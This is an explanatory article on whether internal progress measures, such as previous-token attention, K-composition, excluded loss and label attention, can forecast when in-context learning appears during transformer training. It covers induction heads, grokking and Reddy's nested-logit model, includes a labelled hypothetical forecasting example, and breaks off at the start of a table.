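# Hidden progress measures that forecast the onset of in-context learning during training

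## In-context learning, its sudden onset and the induction circuit

In-context learning (ICL) is a model's use of information in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model might be unable to guess an unusual surname at the start of a story but complete it correctly a page later, because it has learned the name in context. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, often acquire this ability suddenly during training. The onset of ICL is the training step or token count at which a specified measure of ICL crosses a specified threshold.

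A progress measure is a quantity, computed from a network's weights, activations or outputs, that tracks the network's movement towards a solution it has not yet reached. The progress is hidden if the measure changes while the loss, the network's prediction error, shows no transition. Much of the interest in these measures is that they might warn of a transition before it happens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) noted that capabilities that form abruptly could include dangerous ones, and proposed the onset of in-context learning as a case that researchers can study closely.

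### Measuring in-context learning

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero.

Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near the beginning, because more text precedes them. Olsson and colleagues define ICL as this fall in loss along the context, following earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws. Another common definition, from the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. The fall in loss reflects everything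 in a text that helps prediction, and measuring it doesn't require choosing tasks, but it does not isolate a particular skill.

The usual summary of the falling loss is the ICL score. If $L_k$ is the average loss at the $k$-th token over many texts, then

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

A higher score means more in-context learning. A model with an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 nats at the 500th has a score of 0.4, so it gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (as a geometric mean) at the later position. Papers differ on the sign. Olsson and colleagues define the score as the 500th-token loss minus the 50th, so more ICL makes it more negative, but they use the opposite order elsewhere in the paper. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, subtract the 500th-token loss from the 50th, as here, and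 call the result the token-loss difference.

The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Olsson and colleagues evaluated texts of 512 tokens, so the 500th is close to the end, while the first 50 are usually enough to identify the language and the type of document. They report that other choices did not change their conclusions.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction circuit, a pair of components in different layers of the network. Given a sequence A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, the circuit raises the predicted probability that B comes next.

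Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how it does so. A transformer holds a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Later layers can therefore read what an early layer wrote unless some component removes it. Most layers contain several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which acts on each position separately.

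An attention head computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, where $x$ is the residual stream. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j).$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one across positions $j$. (The formula omits a constant scaling factor.) The head then adds $W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ controls where the information comes from, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ controls what the head copies.

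Suppose A stands at position 1, B at position 2, and A again at position 20. The circuit works as follows:

- In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 puts most of its attention weight on position 1 and writes a trace of A into B's residual stream. The vector at position 2 now encodes both B and the fact that A came before it.
- In a later layer, an induction head at position 20 forms a query from A. Its key at position 2 comes from the trace of A that the previous-token head left there, so query and key match and the attention weight goes to position 2.
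- The induction head copies B from position 2 to position 20, which raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The circuit works for any tokens A and B, even random ones that never occurred together in training. It requires two layers of attention because, in an ordinary first layer, the key at position 2 contains information about B but not about the token before it, so no head there can match on that earlier token.

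The link between the two heads is K-composition, the degree to which a later head's keys read what an earlier head has written. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, Elhage and colleagues measure it as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtract the value expected from random matrices of the same shape. In the two-layer model they took apart, the only sizeable composition of any kind ran from a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, to a few second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. K-composition needs only the weights and no text, which makes it cheap to follow through training. But the formula does not contain the earlier head's own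 attention pattern, so a high value does not establish that the earlier head attends to the previous token. That takes a separate measurement.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported tests of how much this idealised account leaves out. In two-layer models, his group replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

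Some models can also produce the same behaviour in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of heads that find the earlier copy of A, retrieve its position, and shift that position forward by one. This mechanism doesn't need a previous-token head, so a forecast based on previous-token attention could miss it.

Researchers find induction heads with the prefix-matching score, the average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. For a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, the score of a head is

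$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\; i+1}.$$

A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention on the token that induction would predict. The test sequences use random tokens so that ordinary word statistics can't affect the score. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated once, while Olsson and colleagues used four copies of 25 random tokens. The score measures only whether a head attends to the right token, not whether it then raises that token's probability, as an induction head should. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the token they attended to, and did not count these as induction heads.

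### The phase change of 2022

Olsson and colleagues tracked both scores during the training of 34 transformers, with one training run for each. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the ICL score rose abruptly early in training. It went from below about 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. The final score was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. In the smallest models, which had up to six layers, the rise came between 1 and 3 billion tokens.

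Prefix-matching scores shot up in the same window. The training loss also showed a bump, a short stretch of visibly steeper improvement, which the authors describe as the only place where the curve is not convex. Ordinary one-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much ICL. (A one-layer model altered so that its keys mix in the preceding token did gain it.)

Individual predictions changed as the circuit would suggest. During the window, on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model got better at predicting the final token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that had already appeared. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

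The evidence linking induction heads to ICL is strongest for small models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from these models one at a time and found that almost all ICL came from induction heads. For most other heads, removal raised the ICL score, probably because damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute. The score is a difference, so it can rise without any new skill. They consider the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run it on their large models, where the evidence was correlational. That correlation could reflect a common cause, since the window might be when the network first learns to combine heads across layers, with induction heads as one of several results.

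The large models also had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, with the number of steps doubling from one to the next. For models with a constant number of tokens per step, this puts snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. Data this coarse can show that two things changed at around the same time, but can hardly show which changed first. The small models had a snapshot every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so they provide much better evidence about the order.

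The similar onset times across model sizes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, and the small and large models shared a context window of 8,192 tokens. Olsson and colleagues argue that no scheduled change in the training settings explains when the onset occurs. In the small models, however, the learning-rate warm-up, during which the size of the weight updates increases, ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the range where the change occurred. The experiment was not designed to test how the onset would move under different settings.

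### Few-shot learning and other heads

A sudden rise in the ICL score may not mean a sudden rise in few-shot ability. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in a prompt. In GPT-J, an open language model, some of the most influential of these heads were induction heads. Others attended to the answers in the worked examples but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

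Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured few-shot accuracy. Disabling the top heads of either kind lowered accuracy. Because the two kinds overlap in behaviour, Yin and Steinhardt also disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this did about as much damage as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

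By contrast, the ICL score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, disabling either kind of head affected the score little more than disabling random heads. This fits poorly with the 2022 results on small models, although Yin and Steinhardt's models all had MLPs and they disabled heads in a different way.

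The two abilities are still related in time. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the point where induction heads appeared, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. But accuracy kept rising gradually for the rest of training, with no second jump. A measure that forecasts the sudden rise in the ICL score would therefore forecast at most the start of few-shot learning, and would be of little use for predicting how good a model eventually becomes at it.

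### Toy models and released checkpoints

Researchers study the order of events in two main ways. One is to strip the problem down until they can solve it with mathematics. Ordinary training moves the weights $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss $L$. Gradient flow is the limit in which the steps become infinitely small, and the weights follow the differential equation

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

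A solvable toy model is a network and a task simple enough for researchers to solve this equation by hand, either exactly or to a good approximation. The solution can include a formula for how long the loss stays on a plateau, a stretch in which it hardly changes. Plateaus arise near saddle points, where the gradient is almost zero although the weights are not at a minimum.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the training of a small transformer with just 19 numbers. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head, whose appearance drives the drop in loss. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. The task is artificial and the network is simplified, so an onset time derived from it does not carry over directly to a language model.

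The other way is to examine real training runs after the fact. Some developers release series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, used eight checkpoints from each of seven models in Pythia, a suite released by the research group EleutherAI. Anyone can compute a new measure on old checkpoints without paying for the training. But the gaps between checkpoints limit how precisely researchers can date a change, and the developer has already chosen the data and settings.

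There is some reason to expect changes inside the network before in-context learning appears. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small transformer to label items from examples in its context. The network first learned to choose at random between the two available labels, and then its loss fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite this work as evidence that a sharp drop in loss can be the sum of gradual changes in many heads. They also caution that nearly all claims of early warning are retrospective, since researchers usually study the finished mechanism and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. A real forecast would require researchers to set the rule for issuing a warning before the onset.

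The induction circuit suggests where to look for a hidden progress measure. A standard induction head has nothing to match on until a previous-token head has written to the residual stream, so previous-token attention might rise first. The two heads might also grow together, because the circuit is useful only when both are in place. It is still unsettled whether previous-token attention, K-composition or any other internal quantity changes before the ICL score does, and how far in advance.

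## When an internal measure counts as a forecast

A quantity inside the network can change before the onset of in-context learning and still be useless as a warning. To turn a progress measure into a warning, researchers have to choose a threshold and raise an alarm when the measure first crosses it. If the alarm comes at step $a$ and the onset at step $\tau$, then

$$\text{lead time} = \tau - a.$$

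A leading indicator crosses a preset threshold before the onset. A coincident indicator changes at the onset itself, so its lead time is about zero. A false alarm is an alarm with no onset within a stated horizon, such as the next 100 million tokens. Without a horizon, no alarm could count as false, because the onset might still come later.

The best-known examples of hidden progress come from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the network has to learn.

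### Hidden progress in parity and modular arithmetic

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct label is the product of $k$ of them:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

The network has to learn the set $S$ of relevant positions from examples. A guess that includes all but one of the right positions matches the label no more often than chance. In most of the trained networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly.

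This could happen if training were a random search that eventually stumbled on $S$. But a random search sometimes gets lucky early, and in a million runs none finished far sooner than usual. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times even when they saw different examples. Instead, Barak and colleagues found that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant weights from the start, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. To follow this, they measured how far the most-changed weight had moved:

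$$\rho(t) = \max_i |w_i(t) - w_i(0)|.$$

A relevant weight drifts by an amount roughly proportional to $t$, while noise in the updates moves a weight by only about $\sqrt{t}$, so the drift eventually dominates. The growth of $\rho$ on the plateau clearly differed from its growth in training on noise. The loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had outgrown all the others. Barak and colleagues plotted this but did not report a lead time.

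In a simplified network, their equations go further and give the date. This network multiplies $k$ sums, each over its own block of inputs, and each block contains one relevant input. If all weights start at 1, then under gradient flow every relevant weight $v$ obeys $dv/dt = v^{k-1}$ and the irrelevant weights don't move. For $k \geq 3$, the solution becomes infinite at time $T = 1/(k-2)$, and the time remaining is

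$$T - t = \frac{v^{2-k}}{k-2}.$$

The error stays close to 50% until $v$ is comparable to the square root of the block size. With $k = 4$ and blocks of 100 inputs, $v$ reaches that level, about 10, when 99% of the time has passed. Halfway through, $v$ has risen only from 1 to about 1.4. Anyone who knew the equation could still calculate the remaining time from $v$, which is about as good as a progress measure can get, but researchers have no such equation for a language model.

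In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead derived their measures from a network that had finished training. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs as training data. The network soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Barez and colleagues describe this delayed generalisation, called grokking, as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

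The finished network turned each number into angles at a few "key frequencies" and added the angles with trigonometric identities. It used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures from this:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the network's output except a constant and the components at the key frequencies. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone.
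- Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the components at the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of on memorised answers.

Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. An alarm triggered when the excluded loss started to rise would therefore have come about 8,000 epochs before the drop began.

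However, that alarm would have been little help in predicting when grokking would happen. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other random seeds. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but grokking came at different times, so the alarm would have sounded at about the same epoch however far off grokking was. They acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the transition will happen.

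Excluded loss also has no obvious counterpart in ordinary language-model training, where the model rarely sees the same text twice and has less chance to memorise it. In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated parts of random sequences, a task that calls for induction heads. The loss fell abruptly when every step used new sequences, but grokking appeared only when they limited the training set to 512 examples.

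### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in transformers that never saw the same training data twice. They trained the models on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and breadth-first search (a way of exploring a network of linked points). In six of the tasks, the loss of the best models improved slowly or barely at all as the computing budget grew, and then dropped quickly.

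They then used linear probes to test whether the networks represented intermediate results of the standard algorithm, such as the carry in addition. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from a network's residual stream. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples that the network had not trained on, and compared it with an identical probe on a network with random weights. Some variables, including the carry for the early digits, became readable before the loss dropped, and Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. Others, such as the next digit of the first number in an addition, became readable only during or after the drop.

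Naidu and colleagues' main plots compare separate runs with different computing budgets, so they don't show how long before the drop quiet features would appear within one run. Other plots follow single runs, and the features appear before the drop there too. Both sets of plots show this lead, but the paper gives no number for it.

The carry clearly matters to a network that can add. When Naidu and colleagues erased it from a model trained on 16-bit addition, the loss rose from less than one billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But this model had already learned to add, so the test doesn't show what the carry contributed during the plateau. They suggest that a few correct carries do little to reduce the loss because the rest of the answer is still wrong. Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the transition, perhaps because the networks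 switched to another representation, so a researcher who studied only the finished networks could miss them.

### The tests of a forecast

These studies establish that the loss can hide progress. To count as a forecast, a measure has to meet several further conditions.

To count as a forecast, an internal measure must be computable from the current checkpoint and earlier ones. Weight movement meets this condition, and so do linear probes if researchers know which variables to look for. Excluded loss in its original form does not, because it relies on key frequencies taken from the end of training.

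Researchers must also fix the threshold beforehand. Once a training run is complete, they can nearly always find some value that a rising measure crossed shortly before the onset. The same problem arises if they try twenty measures and report the one that moved first. In a fair test, they set the measure, threshold and horizon on some runs and apply them unchanged to others.

To count as a forecast, a measure must not signal an onset in runs where none follows. Many internal quantities rise during any training run, so a study of only successful runs can't distinguish a forecast of in-context learning from a sign that training is under way. Nanda and colleagues included a run without an onset for comparison. Without weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, their network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise. The random-weight comparison in the work on quiet features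 instead checks what a probe can read from an untrained network.

Suitable controls for in-context learning are easy to make, such as one-layer transformers or models with very short contexts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two-layer models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer did not form induction heads. If a previous-token score rose as much in those models as in models that do form induction heads, it would be a poor predictor of in-context learning.

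A forecast must be informative about the date of onset as well as the direction of change. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that is statistically related to the time remaining. They point out that this definition admits trivial measures, such as the number of steps taken so far by an algorithm that works through a fixed list of possible answers. A stricter test is to check whether runs with earlier alarms also have earlier onsets, and how far the predicted dates are from the actual ones.

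Finally, the forecast should beat baselines that don't use the model's internals. The simplest baseline always predicts the average onset from earlier runs. A stronger one is the formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts the onset from batch size and context length before training starts. An internal measure that can't improve on these baselines isn't useful for predicting the onset, although it may still help explain what the network is doing.

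### Measures that need the answer in advance

The first condition rules out many measures because they are defined by their similarity to the finished solution. One measure of progress towards in-context learning compares each checkpoint's attention with the final model's attention pattern. Other studies identify the heads in the final circuit and trace them back through training. Linear probes don't require the final model, but they require a known algorithm, because researchers must choose what to probe for, such as a carry in arithmetic.

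An earlier run can supply the missing knowledge if the new run reaches the same solution in the same form. The key frequencies do not transfer. They were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, but 2, 9, 19 and 31 with another seed. The algorithm, however, was the same in both runs and in all the models that learned to generalise with weight decay, including models with two layers and other moduli. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. This requires no knowledge of the new run's final weights, and they report that the curves looked broadly similar.

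The same approach works for the induction circuit. The position of the previous-token head can differ between runs, so knowing it in one model is little help in finding the head in another. But researchers know from earlier models to look for such a head, so they can measure every head's attention to the preceding token at each checkpoint and take the highest value. However, the highest of several hundred scores is more likely to be large by chance than the highest of 16, so a threshold set on a small model could produce false alarms on a large one.

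Nanda and colleagues think researchers could plausibly work out a mechanism in small models and use it to track part of the behaviour of larger ones, citing work on induction heads as an example. This is reasonable for in-context learning, because the same kind of circuit has appeared in models of many sizes. It doesn't help with a capability that no earlier model has had. Forecasts based on general properties of training, such as the curvature of the loss, would not require knowing the mechanism. Researchers have tried using curvature to warn of grokking.

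### How the choice of outcome affects the lead

Even when a measure meets all these conditions, its lead time depends on what researchers count as the onset. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four quantities during the training of a 125-million-parameter language model, with a batch size of 16 and a context of 128 tokens. Two measured individual heads: the best prefix-matching score and the best logit attribution, which is how much a head directly raises the score of the correct token. The other two measured the whole model's recall on repeated random sequences, as accuracy and as the average rank of the correct token among all possible tokens.

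All four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest. Accuracy improves only when the correct token becomes the model's top choice, so a token that rises from last place in the 50,257-token vocabulary to second adds nothing to it, even though the model has learned most of what it needs. The average rank reflects that improvement, and it changed together with the attention scores.

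Prefix matching therefore looks like a leading indicator if it is compared only with accuracy, but it changed at the same time as the average rank. Aoyama and colleagues write elsewhere that recall always improves after the attention scores do, but in the run they plot, only accuracy improved later. They describe a single model here, and its checkpoints were up to 10 million tokens apart between 10 and 100 million tokens of training, so small differences in timing are uncertain. The ICL score should behave more like the average rank than like accuracy, since the loss falls whenever the right token gains probability.

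The choice of ability matters as well as the choice of metric. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on sequences that switch between several series of numbers. Each series consists of five-dimensional points that follow the rule

$$x_{i+1} = U x_i,$$

where $U$ is a random matrix of a kind that preserves lengths. The model has to infer $U$ from the context. A label marks the start of each segment, and when a label returns, the model has to resume the series that it marked before.

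Daniels and colleagues scored every ability by squared error and found three different patterns:

- The model gradually got better at predicting the first series in its context, with no sudden onset.
- Its ability to start afresh on a new series began to improve markedly after about 2 million training examples.
- Its ability to recall a series from the label alone showed no progress at first and then improved sharply. The change came at about 15 million examples when the context contained one earlier series, and nearer 25 million when it contained five.

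The last of these concerns only the first point after a returning label. The model learned to predict the second and later points much earlier in training, because it could identify the series from the point it had just seen. Daniels and colleagues found that swapping in the wrong label sharply raised the error on the first point late in training but hardly changed the errors on later points. They also found a similar gap in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, which learned to predict the second token of a translation before it learned to predict the first.

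All three abilities are measured with the same metric, so the metric alone can't explain the differences. An alarm at 5 million examples would come at least 10 million examples before label-based recall but 3 million after the model began to restart on new series. A claim about lead time therefore has to specify the ability, the measure and the threshold.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train ten models for 200 million tokens each and track the highest previous-token score across all heads. They define onset as the point where the ICL score reaches 0.2 nats and count an alarm as false if no onset follows within 100 million tokens.

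They use runs 1 to 5 to set the rule. In run 5, in-context learning never appears and the previous-token score peaks at 0.28, so they set the threshold at 0.30. In the other four runs, onset comes on average 25 million tokens after the score crosses 0.30, so they forecast onset 25 million tokens after the crossing. The constant guess is 80 million tokens, the average onset in runs 1 to 4. They then apply both the forecast rule and the constant guess, unchanged, to runs 6 to 10. All figures in the table are in millions of tokens.

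| Run | Alarm | Onset | Lead time | Error of the forecast | Error of the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | none | none | – | – | – |
| 6 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| 7 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | none | false alarm | – | – |

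On the first five runs the measure looks excellent. It has no false alarms, and its average date error is 5 million tokens, half that of the constant guess. On the new runs, an alarm still precedes every onset, with an average lead time of 27.5 million tokens. But one alarm in five is false, and the average date error is

$$\frac{15 + 15 + 5 + 15}{4} = 12.5 \text{ million tokens},$$

compared with 10 million for the constant guess. The measure consistently moves first, yet it dates the onset no better than a guess that ignores the model. (Four onsets are too few to conclude that it is actually worse, and the constant guess would have been wrong about run 10 as well.)

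If the researchers had looked at all ten runs before choosing the threshold, they might have raised it just above the highest score in run 10 and reported no false alarms.

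## Early signals in a small in-context classification model

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, looked for measures that rise before in-context learning appears in a small transformer. Reddy then removed these early rises and checked whether in-context learning still appeared. This tests whether the transition depends on a rise or only comes after it.

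### The task and the network

Each sequence contains $N$ items, each followed by its label, and ends with a target item whose label the network has to predict:

$$x_1, \ell_1, x_2, \ell_2, \ldots, x_N, \ell_N, x_q, \;?$$

An item is a vector of 63 random numbers, and items of the same class are nearly identical. Each class has one of $L$ labels, and several classes can share a label. Most experiments used $N = 8$ and $L = 32$. At least one item in the context belongs to the target's class, so the network can find a matching item and copy the label that follows it, as an induction circuit does.

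The network can also memorise the label of every class, which Reddy calls in-weights learning. It learned in context instead when there were more classes, more variation within each class, or more copies of the target's class in the context. If only some of the training sequences guaranteed a match for the target, the network always ended up memorising. To study the onset of in-context learning, Reddy therefore mixed in sequences made entirely of new classes with random labels, where memorisation doesn't help. These sequences made up 80% of the training data in the run that illustrates the transition.

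The network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs between them. A three-layer classifier then takes the vector at the target's position as input and outputs a probability for each label. Reddy ran every experiment with six random seeds and measured in-context learning as accuracy on sequences of new classes with random labels.

### What moved before the transition

Accuracy rose slowly, then jumped to nearly 100%. Just before the jump, the attention patterns still showed no visible structure, and tokens in the first layer spread their attention evenly. Reddy suspected that the network had learned to guess among the labels in the context. With 32 labels in total and eight in the context, this strategy raises accuracy from 1/32, or about 3%, to 1/8, or 12.5%, and doesn't require the network to match items.

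Reddy defined four progress measures, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences:

- Previous-token attention is the attention that a token in layer 1 pays to the token before it.
- Correct-label attention is the attention that the target pays in layer 2 to the correct label.
- Label attention is the total attention that the target pays in layer 2 to all the labels in the context.
- Context-label probability is the probability that the network predicts one of the labels in the context, whether or not it is the right one.

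Label attention and context-label probability rose during the slow phase, before the transition. These early signals came from a cruder strategy that the network learned first. Previous-token attention and correct-label attention, which describe the induction circuit most directly, changed at the transition, so they did not forecast it.

The pattern was very similar in all six seeds. But Reddy aligned the curves at the step where each run reached 50% accuracy, which makes the order of events easy to see but removes the training step at which each one happened. The aligned curves therefore don't show whether seeds with an earlier rise in label attention also had an earlier transition. Reddy set no alarm threshold and reported no lead times.

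The early progress was also partly visible in the loss. A network that guesses uniformly among the eight context labels has a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats, compared with $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ nats for one that guesses uniformly among all 32 labels.

### Removing the early signals

To test what the transition depends on, Reddy built a smaller model in which three trainable numbers control all the attention. In layer 1, the preceding token gets a score of $\beta_1$ and every other token gets zero. In layer 2, each position gets a score of

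$$\alpha \, m + \beta_2 \, b,$$

where $m$ measures how well the target matches what layer 1 wrote at that position, and $b$ is 1 for labels and 0 for items. After the usual softmax, a trained classifier reads the result. The parameter $\beta_1$ controls previous-token attention, $\alpha$ controls correct-label attention, and $\beta_2$ lets the target favour labels in general. The four measures changed in much the same way as in the full network, although the transition came sooner and cut the slow phase short.

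Reddy then fixed $\beta_2$ at zero, so that the target could no longer favour labels over items. Previous-token attention and correct-label attention developed as before, and the abrupt transition still occurred. Extra label attention, which had come first in the normal runs, was therefore not necessary for the transition. This agrees with *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where the induction head also formed without outside help.

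A measure can give useful warning of an event without causing it, but such a measure can stop predicting the event if the training setup changes. If $\beta_2$ were fixed at zero, for example, in-context learning would still emerge, but label attention would no longer give early warning of it.

Reddy's other experiment removed the slow phase by setting $L = N = 8$, so that every sequence contained each label exactly once. Guessing among the context labels is then the same as guessing among all labels, so the network gains nothing by learning to do it. Only two of six seeds reached the in-context solution, while the other four improved slowly and reached a worse one. Likewise, the full network reliably learned in context when $L > N$ but not when $L = N$.

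This suggests that the crude guessing strategy helps the network develop the induction circuit. The evidence is less direct than for label attention, because setting $L = N$ changes the task rather than just switching off one part of the network. Context-label probability is also a poor alarm in this setting. Every label is in the context, so the probability is 100% from the first step, and any threshold would trigger an alarm immediately in all six runs. Four of those alarms would be false.

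Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a similar effect in a one-layer transformer with only two labels. In ordinary random sequences, one label is usually a little more common than the other, so it is slightly more likely to be the target's label. When they forced every context to contain equal numbers of both labels, many more seeds failed to learn in context. In both studies, removing a weak statistical clue made the in-context solution harder to reach.

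### Three nested logits

Reddy explained the abrupt transition with an even simpler model. It keeps $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$, drops $\beta_2$, and replaces the classifier with a single number, $\xi$. This number measures how much more strongly the classifier's output for a label responds to that label than to any other. At $\xi = 0$, the classifier can't tell the labels apart.

The calculation has three stages, one for each layer:

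1. In layer 1, the correct label attends to the item before it with weight $a = e^{\beta_1}/(e^{\beta_1} + N)$. The $N$ in the denominator stands for the typical number of other tokens competing for attention.
2. In layer 2, the correct label gets a score of $y = \alpha a$. The sequence has $2N + 1$ tokens and the others have a score of zero, so the target pays the correct label attention of $e^y/(e^y + 2N)$.
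3. The classifier gives the correct label a higher score than its competitors. Its lead is $z$ over each of the other $N - 1$ labels in the context, and $z'$ over each of the $L - N$ labels that are absent:

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,\xi.$$

The loss, written $\mathcal{L}$ because $L$ is the number of labels, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right).$$

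A logit is an input to a softmax. Here $\beta_1$ goes into the softmax of layer 1, the output of that softmax helps set the score in layer 2, and the output of layer 2 feeds the classifier's softmax. Reddy therefore calls the three logits nested.

Suppose training starts with all three parameters at zero. Then $y$, $z$ and $z'$ are also zero, and the loss is $\ln L$. A small increase in $\xi$ does nothing to $z$, because the factor $e^y - 1$ is zero, but it increases $z'$ at a rate of $1/(2N+1)$. Differentiating the loss gives

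$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi} = -\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{L-N}{2N+1} = -\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}.$$

For $L = 32$ and $N = 8$, the size of this gradient is $24/(32 \times 17)$, or about 0.044. It is small, but it is the only gradient that isn't zero. Attention to the correct label is worthless until the classifier can make use of it, so the gradient for $\alpha$ starts out proportional to $\xi$. Previous-token attention is worthless unless layer 2 also looks for what it writes, so the gradient for $\beta_1$ is proportional to $\xi\alpha$. Under gradient flow near the starting point, and with the same values of $L$ and $N$,

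$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} \approx 0.044, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 0.0060\,\xi, \qquad \frac{d\beta_1}{dt} \approx 0.0054\,\xi\alpha.$$

It follows that $\xi$ grows in proportion to $t$, $\alpha$ to $t^2$ and $\beta_1$ to $t^4$. When the elapsed time doubles, $\xi$ doubles, $\alpha$ becomes four times as large and $\beta_1$ sixteen times. Solving the full equations numerically gives approximately these values:

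| Time $t$ | $\xi$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | Context-label probability | Previous-token attention | Loss (nats) |
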